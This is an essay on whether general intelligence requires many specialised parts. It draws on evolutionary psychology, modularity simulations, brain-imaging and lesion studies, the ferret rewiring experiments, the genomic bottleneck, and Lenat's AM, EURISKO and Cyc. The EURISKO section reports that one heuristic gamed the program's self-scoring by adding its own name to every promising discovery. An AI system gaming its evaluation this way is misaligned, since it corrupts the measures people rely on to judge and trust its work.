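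Cosmides and Tooby argued that selection preserves whatever solved the problems ancestors had, and that those problems need different solutions. A rule that works well for choosing food, for example, works badly for choosing a mate. A general-purpose learner would need a sign of success common to all these problems, but the one that matters to evolution is how many descendants an animal leaves, which can't be known until after the animal has died. Nobody could learn some useful facts by trial and error soon enough to benefit, such as the fact that the children of close relatives are more often unhealthy. A learner with no built-in preferences would also have too many possibilities to consider, which is the combinatorial explosion again.

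This is a strong case against a learner that starts with nothing. But evolution could also provide a few particular drives and aversions, such as hunger and disgust at the idea of sex with a sibling, and leave most of the rest to general learning. The animal would then have specialised desires but use general learning to satisfy them.

Whether there are too many possibilities to search depends on what feedback the learner gets. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. Gradient descent provides something like a click for every weight, because the gradient shows which way to move each one. The comparison is inexact, since the best value for one weight depends on the others, but a general learner with billions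 of weights doesn't have to adjust them blindly.

### Yudkowsky's supersystem

Yudkowsky took a good deal from Cosmides and Tooby, but the parts he described are of a different kind. He saw intelligence as a *supersystem* of interdependent subsystems, most of which specialise in jobs inside the mind. He compared them to the heart, a highly specialised organ that supplies the oxygen the body needs whether it is hunting or asleep. In the same way, a memory system could be specialised in how it works and still contribute to everything a person thinks about, so a mind with specialised parts may have general abilities.

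Yudkowsky attributed single-principle shortcuts to "physics envy", since physicists can explain motion with a few equations. He pointed out that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. He also thought physics envy led researchers to discard useful work. Before Cyc, Lenat had written EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb could modify one another. Its results were unusual, though perhaps exaggerated, but hardly anyone reused its methods. Yudkowsky thought researchers had treated it as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have kept it as a useful component.

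To explain how evolution builds something with interdependent parts, Yudkowsky used a simplified eye that requires five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of the population, the chance that somebody had all five would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Almost everyone with the lens gene would lack at least one of the others, so the gene would rarely help its owner and could not spread. If each gene instead occurred in 99% of the population, about 95% of people would have a complete eye.

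Yudkowsky used the figure of 1 in 3,125 to show that a complicated adaptation has to be nearly universal within a species, not to measure how unlikely eyes are to evolve. Such an adaptation evolves as new genes spread one after another, each useful in a population where the earlier ones are already common. He concluded that people share almost all of their mental machinery, and that AI researchers should be more interested in what separates a person from an amoeba than in what makes one person cleverer than another.

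This condition is stricter than Hora's, because a new part of an animal has to be worth having straight away, while a watch subassembly only has to hold together. Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors therefore became more and more complicated for reasons other than general intelligence, until they happened to have the parts from which it could develop.

### Hanson's toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that an evolved brain might be general because it contains many more tools than any one task requires. He compares it to single-celled organisms, which make a large set of enzymes, including many they don't need in their present surroundings. Making the extra enzymes uses resources, but it lets the organisms live in a wider range of places and gives random mutations more to act on. The skeleton has no spare bones, and Hanson thinks it adapts more slowly as a result.

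He illustrates the idea with electronic circuits in which sixteen logic gates connect four input lines to four output lines. The genes determine the gates and the wiring, and survival depends only on which outputs follow from which inputs. Very many circuits produce the same outputs, so a mutation can rearrange the wiring without harm, although almost any change breaks something in a circuit with no spare gates. Harmless changes can accumulate until a useful new circuit is only one mutation away.

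Hanson is wrong that four gates would be enough to produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, which would make sixteen four times as many as necessary. There are 2⁶⁴ such mappings and at most 2⁵² ways to wire up four gates of this kind, so four gates can produce at most one mapping in 4,096. Fewer of the sixteen gates are spare than he suggests. But there are still vastly more sixteen-gate circuits than mappings, and his argument relies on that redundancy.

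In Hanson's view, a brain needs a big collection of tools and a simple, general way to search for combinations that work. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually as people collect more tools, and he and Yudkowsky argued over this when the Go program AlphaGo Zero appeared. But if the general search is good enough, it may be able to make some of the tools as well as combine them.

### Evolving modules on a computer

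Biologists evolve small networks on a computer to see when parts appear, since they can't rerun the evolution of the brain. They call a network *modular* if it has clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, which is close to what Simon meant by nearly decomposable. Modular networks are easier to alter, because a change in one cluster does little to the others. But this advantage doesn't explain how they evolve, because selection acts on immediate benefits and being easy to alter helps only in the long run.

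In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tried changing the task. Their networks had to combine the answers to two small problems, which stayed the same, but the rule for combining them kept switching, for instance from "both must be true" to "either must be true". These networks evolved modules and adapted quickly to each switch, while networks with one fixed goal became tangled and adapted slowly. A later study found that bacteria whose surroundings change more often have more modular metabolisms. But it is unclear how many natural environments pose new problems that reuse the pieces of old ones, or whether they change often enough to favor modules.

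Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler explanation, that connections have physical drawbacks. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal. In their simulation, each network's task was to detect whether an artificial retina of eight pixels showed an "object", meaning one of certain patterns, on both the left and the right side. A network's score was the share of the 256 possible images it classified correctly. They evolved 50 populations for 25,000 generations with selection for the score alone, and another 50 in which selection also favoured short connections, though only a quarter of the time. They then took networks with perfect scores and changed the task from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side, or the reverse.

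| | Selection for score alone | Selection for score and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (0 means no more than in a random network) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | never | 56% of runs |
| Median score of the best networks | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

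So saving wire produced the modules, without any change in the task or selection for adaptability. Faster adaptation was a side effect. Saving wire also made it easier to find a perfect solution, perhaps because a network with fewer connections has fewer things to get right.

These results give the aggregation argument only limited support. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each level of modularity and found perfect scores at every level, even among the tangled networks, so the task did not require modules. Penalizing connections also produced some modularity, though less, on a task that cannot be divided because it depends on all eight pixels at once. Some divisions in a real brain may likewise exist to save wiring, in which case they are weak evidence of what thinking requires. The networks were also tiny, and the experimenters had chosen a main task that splits neatly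 into left and right halves.

In Daedalus, Papert gave another reason for separate parts, one that concerns learning rather than a shortage of wire. Tasks learned together can interfere with each other. His example was a small neural network that needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to say whether two binary digits differ. This task combines two easier ones, saying yes when the digits are 1 and 0 and saying yes when they are 0 and 1. A network learns either of these alone much more readily than both together. For the simplest kind of network, he and Minsky had proved that combining tasks can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert suspected that bigger networks would have the same trouble and would scale very badly. That forecast now looks wrong, since networks with billions of weights learn a great many tasks at once, but interference can still be a reason to give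 tasks separate parts.

### Putnam's tinkerer and Dennett's gadget

If evolution did assemble the mind from thousands of makeshift parts, AI researchers might never be able to reproduce it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam worried about this in the same issue of Daedalus. He cited the biologist François Jacob, who compared evolution to a tinkerer in a shop full of spare parts and junk, trying out a bicycle wheel in some other contraption. Most of the tinkerer's ideas fail, but a few work. Putnam suggested that human intelligence might have no "Master Program" and consist of billions of bits of tinkering. To copy it, researchers would have to rediscover an enormous number of separate tricks.

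In one of Putnam's examples, no one who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit, as far as anybody knew. It would be silly to conclude that an Inuit speaker who walked in would lose the language. But it is hard to say which rule of reasoning forbids that conclusion, since people draw similar ones from past experience all the time. Putnam thought that a child who had never considered the matter would still get it right, and that people might have an innate tendency to believe that one doesn't suddenly lose a language for no reason. If much of common sense depends on tendencies like this, there is no short list of rules that would reproduce it.

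Daniel Dennett replied, also in Daedalus, that Putnam had skipped the most interesting possibility. A mind could be a gadget, with elegant solutions in some places and makeshift fixes in others, rather than a crystal governed by a few deep laws or a chaos. Dennett recalled a 1978 debate at which the linguist Noam Chomsky had accepted that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices. Chomsky thought this would be a shame, because psychology would then not be "interesting" in the way physics is. Minsky answered from the audience that psychology might turn out to be like engineering. Dennett noted that the biochemistry of reproduction mixes elegance with improvisation, and biologists have made sense of it anyway. He thought the way to find out about the mind was to build models and see whether they worked.

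In notes added in response, Putnam denied having claimed that success was impossible. He also accepted that evolution's countless modifications might be partly arranged in a hierarchy, and that many principles might explain how the components work together. That left little disagreement, since both men thought the mind was the work of a tinkerer. They still differed over how many separate tricks it contained, but neither had a way to count them.

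Putnam's pessimism was also conditional. He allowed that people might learn language and much else through a general strategy that doesn't depend on the topic, but he saw nobody in AI with an interesting idea of how it would work. He wrote that the time for Daedalus to publish an issue on AI would be when somebody had one. Language models now learn grammar and a large amount of background knowledge through gradient descent, although they need far more text than any child hears. However children learn, engineers no longer face Putnam's choice between an unmanageable list of tricks and an unknown general strategy.

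Calling the mind a kludge, a programmer's word for a clumsy fix that works, can sound like giving up on explaining it. If people blame every failure on one more missing part, no result can count against the theory, and nobody has much reason to look for general principles. This doesn't show that the theory is false, since minds may be hard to understand, but it is a fair complaint about how people use the theory. Biologists who call the panda's "thumb" an improvisation can also say that it is an enlarged wrist bone the panda uses to strip bamboo. Someone who says that an AI system lacks necessary parts should likewise be able to say what it will fail to do without them.

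### What a designer can skip

Most of these reasons for expecting many parts concern the conditions under which evolution works, and engineers work under different ones. Tempus loses his shop because he cannot put down an unfinished watch, but an engineer can keep an unfinished design in a file for years even if it does nothing useful. Engineers also don't have to wait for five genes to become common one after another, since they can add five components in one afternoon and copy the result exactly.

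Yudkowsky concedes all of this. He writes that human designers can plan for general intelligence, while evolution could only reach it by accident, and that designers can introduce several new components in one coordinated upgrade. An artificial mind could therefore develop in the opposite order from our ancestors' minds, which were very complicated long before they were general. It could start out general and primitive and become complicated later, perhaps with its own help. He insists that even the primitive version would need the right set of subsystems. The order in which evolution built ours no longer supports that claim, so it has to rest on an account of what each subsystem does.

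Yudkowsky is also careful about how much he infers from any feature of human minds. People use the machinery of sight and hearing when they think, and one reason may be that it was already there. Early AI researchers tried to do without senses and failed, but he admits one could equally say that they tried to build an intelligence that didn't walk on two legs and failed. To show that the senses matter, one has to explain what they contribute to thought and why nothing simpler would do.

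The fact that every intelligent animal we know of has a complicated brain is only weak evidence for the aggregation argument. A defender might argue that evolution would have found a simpler design by now if there were one. But evolution can reach a design only through a series of useful steps, so it would have missed a simple design whose intermediate stages were useless. The intelligent animals are also not independent trials, since apes, dogs and crows all inherited the same basic brain plan from a common ancestor.

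Some of these reasons do apply to engineering. People who build large systems also want to change one part without breaking the rest, and to find the part that caused a failure. Simon's nearly decomposable systems make both easier, and Papert's interference between tasks could affect a machine as well as an animal. These are reasons to think that building in parts is often the practical approach. They don't show that a mind must have designed parts, and the networks that got perfect scores without modules are a small example of systems that work without them.

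Simon also distinguished between describing a finished thing and giving a procedure for making it. One can define a circle as all the points at the same distance from a centre, or explain how to draw it with a compass. He called the first a blueprint and the second a recipe, and thought DNA was mostly a recipe. The evolutionary argument, if it is right, is only about the length of the blueprint.

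A designer who is free to simplify a mind may still not know what to leave out, and here Yudkowsky's caution seems justified. He gives the example of the machinery that people use to recognise faces. There is some evidence from brain injuries that it also helps people to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. A designer who removed it, thinking that only a social animal would need it, could lose more than face recognition and might not find out until much later.

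## Is the human brain a collection of specialised parts?

The brain's system for recognising faces is one of the best-studied candidates for a specialised part of the mind. The *cortex* is the folded sheet of nerve cells that covers most of the brain. A patch on its underside, the *fusiform face area*, responds much more strongly when a person looks at a face than at an object. This patch lies in roughly the same place in almost everybody, as do other areas and networks that respond to language, to other people's thoughts or to difficult problems.

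This gives the aggregation argument a respectable factual basis. But the argument also depends on these parts being reasonably separate and on evolution having built them, and the evidence on both points is mixed.

### Finding parts with a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to active nerve cells. When somebody looks at a face, many parts of the brain become active, including those that respond to any image. Researchers therefore compare two tasks that differ in one respect and look for places where the activity differs. They have to do this separately for each person because the exact positions of these places vary.

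Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, combined several of these comparisons in one 14-minute scan. Twenty people watched short video clips while answering questions about unrelated recordings. Four of the comparisons were:

| Area or network | More active during | Than during |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | videos of faces | videos of objects |
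| Language network | stories in English | strings of made-up words |
| Area for reasoning about other minds | stories about false beliefs | stories about out-of-date photographs |
| Multiple-demand network | spoken arithmetic | stories in English |

An area near where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to stories about people's out-of-date beliefs than to stories about out-of-date photographs. In one story, Laura goes to camp without braiding her horse's mane, and William braids it while she is away. Listeners have to say whether she comes back assuming that the mane is braided. In a control story, a traffic camera photographs a black car, and somebody then paints the car red. Both stories require listeners to keep track of out-of-date information, but only the first requires them to think about what someone believes.

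Marvi and colleagues used some of the scans to find the spots that responded most to faces, then measured those spots' responses in the other scans. Using the same scans for both steps would have been circular, because they would have chosen the spots for the response they were measuring.

Unlike the other networks, which each have their own subject, the *multiple-demand network* becomes active during many kinds of demanding task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) associates it with mathematical and logical reasoning, and describes a separate network for reasoning about the physical world.

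Specialised and general areas of the brain can be close together. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and neuroscientists have argued ever since about whether "Broca's area" is specialised for language. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned people individually and found that both sides were right. Some parts of the area respond quite specifically to language, and the parts around them respond to many tasks. Averaging scans from several people can blur such boundaries. In *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production*, the language and multiple-demand networks overlapped slightly on the group map but not in any individual.

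### What people lose after brain damage

A brain scan shows that an area is active during a task, but the person might be able to do the task without it. Brain damage is a better test of whether the area is needed. If damage in one place impairs one ability and spares another, the two abilities must depend on at least partly different tissue.

*Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* describes a 24-year-old woman who had trouble recognising faces after epilepsy surgery on her right temporal lobe. She had to identify people by their voices or other cues. She was attending university, and on a memory test she did badly with faces but not with words. She also had problems with visual memory, so her difficulties were not limited to faces.

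The evidence for language is stronger. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* describes people who have lost most of their language after brain damage but can still do arithmetic, play chess and deal with complicated social situations. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues reported in 2018 that damage to the multiple-demand network predicted poorer scores on reasoning tests, while damage to the language network did not. Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues reported in 2004 that patients with damage near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes had difficulty reasoning about other people's false beliefs. Scanning studies more often emphasise the matching area on the right side of the brain, so the location is less settled than the scans alone suggest.

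Such clean cases are unusual, at least in vision. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, which examined 64 patients with damage to the underside of the visual cortex, concluded that patients who have trouble only with faces, only with words or only with objects may exist but are rare. This is partly because a stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, and that tissue need not match a single functional region. Face and word recognition also seem to be spread over more of the brain than the areas that respond most strongly in scans. In *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions in posterior cerebral artery*, three of the six stroke patients who had trouble only with words had damage only in the right hemisphere, although most people read mainly with the left.

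### Massive modularity and its critics

Massive modularity requires far more parts than these. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes the version that Cosmides and Tooby proposed in 1992, in which the mind contains hundreds or thousands of modules. Each module solves one problem that hunter-gatherers faced and has relevant knowledge built in. The modules are also *encapsulated*, meaning that one cannot use the information inside another.

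The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave the hypothesis its fullest defence in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), partly by relaxing it. His modules are distinct systems with their own functions, but they can share components and don't have to be sealed off from the rest of the mind. He drew on Simon's argument that complex systems evolve from semi-independent pieces. He also argued that a mental process that had to search everything a person knows would never finish, so the mind must consist of processes that each search only a small part of it. That is true, but a general-purpose process can also limit its search by using a good rule of thumb.

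The best-known opponent was Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whose *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) started the modern debate. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular. In a visual illusion, for example, two equal lines can still look unequal to somebody who has just measured them, so what the person knows doesn't reach the part that does the seeing. But he thought that deciding what to believe could not work this way. Anything a person knows may turn out to matter, as when a juror considering an alibi needs to remember a bus timetable.

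In 2000 Fodor also asked how a module receives the right inputs. Cosmides and Tooby had proposed a module for detecting people who cheat in social exchanges. Fodor argued that something must first recognise a situation as a social exchange, and that this mechanism must handle situations of every kind. The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 that modules could work like enzymes, which come into contact with thousands of different molecules but act only on those that fit. This explanation works well for faces, which have a recognisable shape, but it is harder to say what features would identify a broken promise.

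Another philosopher, David Buller, objected in *Adapting Minds* (2005) to the claim that evolution designed the modules individually. A young brain grows many more connections than it keeps, and experience helps determine which ones survive. Buller argued that evolution gave us this process, which then produces specialised circuits.

A brain area that does a specialised job in a consistent location did not necessarily evolve for that job. One area that Marvi and colleagues' scan locates, for example, responds selectively to written words and is in roughly the same place in different people. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so the area cannot have evolved for reading. It must develop as people learn to read, probably in a place whose existing connections suit the task.

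Even the face area seems to depend on experience. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador notes that monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, which suggests that something about faces is innate. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop face-selective areas, although they did develop areas for other categories. A simple inborn tendency to look at faces might be enough to start a general learning process, but the evidence for that tendency is mixed, because the monkeys in the 2017 study looked mostly at hands.

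*The Evolution of Intelligence* concludes that the mind has "an intermediate degree of functional and anatomical modularity", and that neuroscience has not found vast numbers of hardwired modules. Scanners could have missed small ones. The smallest unit in Marvi and colleagues' scans was a cube with two-millimetre sides, which in the cortex contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. It is therefore worth continuing to look for small modules, but the limits of the scans give little reason to believe that thousands of them exist.

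### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

Much of the cortex looks similar under a microscope. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of around a hundred nerve cells that spans the thickness of the cortex. On his view, columns in the visual and auditory areas process information in much the same way, and do different jobs because they receive different inputs. If he was right, the cortex has a huge number of parts but very few kinds of part.

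Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, report that some anatomists doubt whether the column serves any particular purpose, and that researchers still dispute how similar columns are. The proposal also covers only the cortex. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's nerve cells and has a quite different structure from the cortex. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, differs in structure from both.

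One way to test Mountcastle's idea is to give one area another area's input. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this with newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. They surgically removed the usual inputs to the auditory *thalamus*, which relays signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye grew in their place, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eye.

In normal visual cortex, a nerve cell responds best to edges at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle lie together in groups, arranged around central points like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same arrangement in the rewired ferrets.

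| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to striped patterns | none | strong | strong |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | – | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of cells with long-range connections to one spot | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angles as normal visual cells, but the map they formed was coarser and less regular. Input from the eye had changed the long-range wiring within the cortex, even though the surgeons had not touched the cortex.

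Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a further experiment that tested what the animals did with these signals. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left. They could still do this after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on that side, but largely lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

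Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, admire the experiments but doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new ability. Detecting a light requires only very basic processing, which the auditory cortex may do anyway, and nobody showed that the ferrets used the map of angles. The auditory and visual cortices also already have similar wiring. They point out that nobody knows whether the same thing would have happened if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is much less like a sensory area.

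This point sensibly limits what the ferret experiments show, but it also gives Mountcastle's view a good deal of support. If auditory cortex can handle visual signals because the two areas already do similar things, there is less reason to think that a separate mechanism had to evolve for each sense.

Makin and Krakauer are also cautious about the evidence from people blind from birth. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over it doubled their reading errors. But the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the brain's touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. Later experiments suggest that the pulses may have disrupted language, and their effects can spread to other parts of the brain. Many "visual" areas also respond to touch or sound in people who can see, so blindness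 may strengthen connections that were already there.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study of 71 children, aged about seven on average when they had the operation, whose cognitive performance changed little afterwards. Severe epilepsy had often already harmed their performance, so it was not necessarily normal. But Han and colleagues note that some people who have the operation early in life develop close-to-normal abilities.

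In *With Childhood Hemispherectomy, One Hemisphere Can Support--But is Suboptimal for--Word and Face Recognition*, Granovetter, Robert and colleagues tested recognition of words and faces, which usually depend more on opposite sides of the brain. If evolution had fixed this arrangement, people without a left hemisphere should have had great trouble with words, and people without a right one with faces. In Pitt Med's *Overheard*, a member of the team reports that participants scored about 80% on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had kept. One hemisphere still performs worse than two, according to the study's title.

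These results are very hard to reconcile with a fixed module for faces on the right and another for words on the left. They are weaker evidence against specialised parts in general, because the two hemispheres are near copies of each other. A person can live well with one kidney, but that doesn't show that a lung could replace the other. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe who processes language on the right, in areas that also respond to language in people with complete brains.

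Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have strokes have lifelong disabilities. They ought to recover very well if any piece of cortex could take over any job. Some do acquire normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, while adults with severe damage there recover much less. Young brains are clearly more adaptable than adult brains, but they seem to rely on areas that were already suited to the work.

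### How much of a brain fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, so it can carry 2 bits of information, and the whole genome can carry about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador compares this with what it would take to list the brain's connections. A brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To pick out one target among 10¹¹ cells takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The list would therefore need

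10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it contained nothing else. Zador rounds the shortfall up to a factor of a million. Even if each cell's targets came from a pool of only 10,000 neighbours, each connection would take about 13 bits to specify, and the list would still be some 200,000 times too long.

The genome of a small enough animal could list every connection between its nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections. At a little over 8 bits per connection, the list would take about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold thousands of copies of it. Worms of the same inbred strain do have nearly identical wiring.

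Human genes must specify rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in 2000 that people have too few genes to determine their behaviour in detail. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in 2004 that genes work more like instructions in a program than like a picture of the result, and that cells can use them in many combinations.

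The genome is large enough to specify many specialised parts, provided that each has a compact description. If only 1% of the genome were available for this and each part needed 10,000 bits, there would be room for 6,000 parts, which is enough for Cosmides and Tooby's theory. Nobody knows how many bits a part needs, so this calculation can't show that the parts exist, but it shows that the size of the genome doesn't rule them out.

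Genes can encode some complicated behaviour. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and Zador describes how pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dug like their biological parents. He thinks that evolution usually provides a scaffold and that learning adds the details. Young rats, for example, have an innate ability to map their surroundings and do so the first time they explore outside the nest, but they have to learn each map.

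Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the same number of connections to argue for more learning. A person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain with 10¹⁴ connections has around 100,000 of them to set for every second of life. Hinton thought that only the constant stream of raw sensation could supply that much information, so people must learn a great deal without anyone telling them the right answers. Zador replies that a colt's ability to walk within hours of birth would be hard to explain by learning from raw sensation, even with a very clever method. He seems right about the colt, but people also learn skills such as algebra, so the two arguments may apply to different abilities.

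Zador's "genomic bottleneck" also counts against the idea that the brain is a large collection of unrelated parts. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, which developed the idea further, found that forcing a network's wiring through a small description favours simple, reusable circuits. Because a genome has limited space, it should be more likely to encode one good circuit repeated in many places than many different circuits, which is roughly what Mountcastle proposed.

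Zador goes further and concludes that only a machine structured like a brain will match human abilities. His own analysis gives a reason to doubt this. He points out that training an artificial network takes the place of both evolution and learning. Training could therefore also produce whatever structure evolution gave animals. He wrote, reasonably in 2019, that networks could not approach a four-year-old's language.

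### Which version of "many parts" fits?

Reading a novel and solving an arithmetic word problem both use the word area and the language network. The novel also requires reasoning about what the characters believe, while the problem relies more on the multiple-demand network. This looks much more like a set of shared parts used in different combinations than like one module for novels and another for arithmetic problems. Kvalsund and Lepperød describe similar findings under the name *neural reuse*, and note that the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson took them as evidence against modules that serve a single subject. A part can still be specialised in what it does while contributing to many tasks, as Yudkowsky suggested with his comparison to the heart.

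For much of the cortex, a general learner with specialised drives and inputs is a better description of how the parts develop. It easily explains the word area and fits the results from the rewired ferrets. But the learner can't be completely general, since the same areas appear in the same places in nearly everybody, and damage to them is often permanent. The cortex apparently starts with inherited connections that make some areas better suited to some jobs, and experience produces much of the remaining specialisation.

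These two descriptions are compatible, because one is about the adult brain and the other its development. Together they support the claim that human minds have many specialised parts, probably dozens at the scale scanners can detect, but not the claim that evolution had to design each one. The parts are consistent across people, which suggests that they are useful for thinking, though a brain might also divide its work to save energy or wiring. Artificial networks don't have those biological constraints, but Han and colleagues report a similar division of work in language models.

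## What happened when researchers assembled minds from hand-built parts?

Several research groups have built the parts of a mind by hand and tried to join them. The largest attempt was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense, which he started after two of his earlier programs stopped producing new ideas.

### From EURISKO to Cyc

Lenat finished the Automated Mathematician (AM) in 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for finding more. One heuristic was to try a slightly looser version of any concept that had very few examples. AM reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but then moved on to dull arithmetic. Lenat could improve its results by adding heuristics, but only temporarily.

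Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also create and alter heuristics. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the space war game Traveller, in which players designed fleets on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. It won again the next year under changed rules. But Lenat went through the program's ideas every morning and removed the bad ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. A human finalist in 1981 had arrived at a similar fleet. EURISKO's ratings of its heuristics were also easy to exploit. One heuristic got almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the discoverers of every promising idea.

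EURISKO eventually stopped finding anything new, as AM had. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they know about many subjects and can apply ideas from one to another. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave the example of a program that treats medicine as a kind of warfare. If the program had a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, it could suggest adding a medical counterpart. They also thought new knowledge is easier to add to a large store, because there is more to compare it with. They therefore planned to enter enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to learn the rest by reading, and later by doing its own experiments.

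### Writing common sense in logic

Cyc's staff write each piece of knowledge, called an *assertion*, in a logical language named CycL. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain the method by asking whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, a question almost anybody could answer.

One relevant assertion is that people love their children:

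∀*x* ∀*y* ((is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*))

This means that if *x* is a person and *y* is *x*'s child, then *x* loves *y*. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction.

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken her first step.
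3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy when somebody they love accomplishes something significant. So the person is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, which contradicts the assumption.

The program can print these steps as its explanation. They are a strong argument but not a proof, since some parents don't love their children and happy people don't always smile. Such exceptions matter more in a longer argument. If each step held 99% of the time, independently, an argument of a hundred steps would hold only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments that long.

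Cyc handles exceptions by comparing the arguments for and against a conclusion, and it generally chooses the more specific one. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard, which suggests that he speaks Spanish at home, but he lives in Vitoria, where most people supposedly speak Basque. Cyc therefore concludes that he speaks Basque. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish, and comparing arguments can't correct a false premise that someone has entered.

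Many assertions are true only in some circumstances. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This isn't true during heart surgery or in total darkness. Cyc's staff therefore put every assertion in one or more *contexts*, each with its own assumptions. In CycL, *ist*(*c*, *p*) means that *p* is true in context *c*. Cyc can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context and answer that there are none in the real world, without contradicting itself. Contexts can also inherit assertions from one another, so nobody has to repeat the general facts about hockey in the context for Canadian professional hockey. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023.

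### One rule instead of a hundred million

Finding common sense to write down is hard because people rarely state it, so Cyc's staff looked for places where a writer had relied on it. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the head must belong to the horse. If "head" were replaced with "roof", the roof would belong to the barn. A staff member could extract the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and generalise the first to "animals have heads". Further facts follow, for instance that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same one all its life.

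General rules greatly reduce the number of facts people have to type in. Suppose someone asks whether Bullwinkle the moose and Mickey Mouse are the same individual. A list of facts about every pair of individuals would need more than 10²⁰ entries. A rule that no moose is a mouse covers all moose and all mice, but with about 10,000 common types of living thing, there would be around 100 million such rules, or half that if each pair appeared only once. Cyc's staff connected it to the standard biological classification and added a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

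The rule covers so many cases because biologists had already sorted living things into a tree. Lenat did the same for about a thousand occupations, with a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors" and one saying that unrelated occupations are more or less separate. This works less well for occupations, since plenty of people are both farmers and soldiers. Still, rules like these make the number of assertions in Cyc a poor measure of how many questions it can answer.

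### Eleven hundred specialised reasoners

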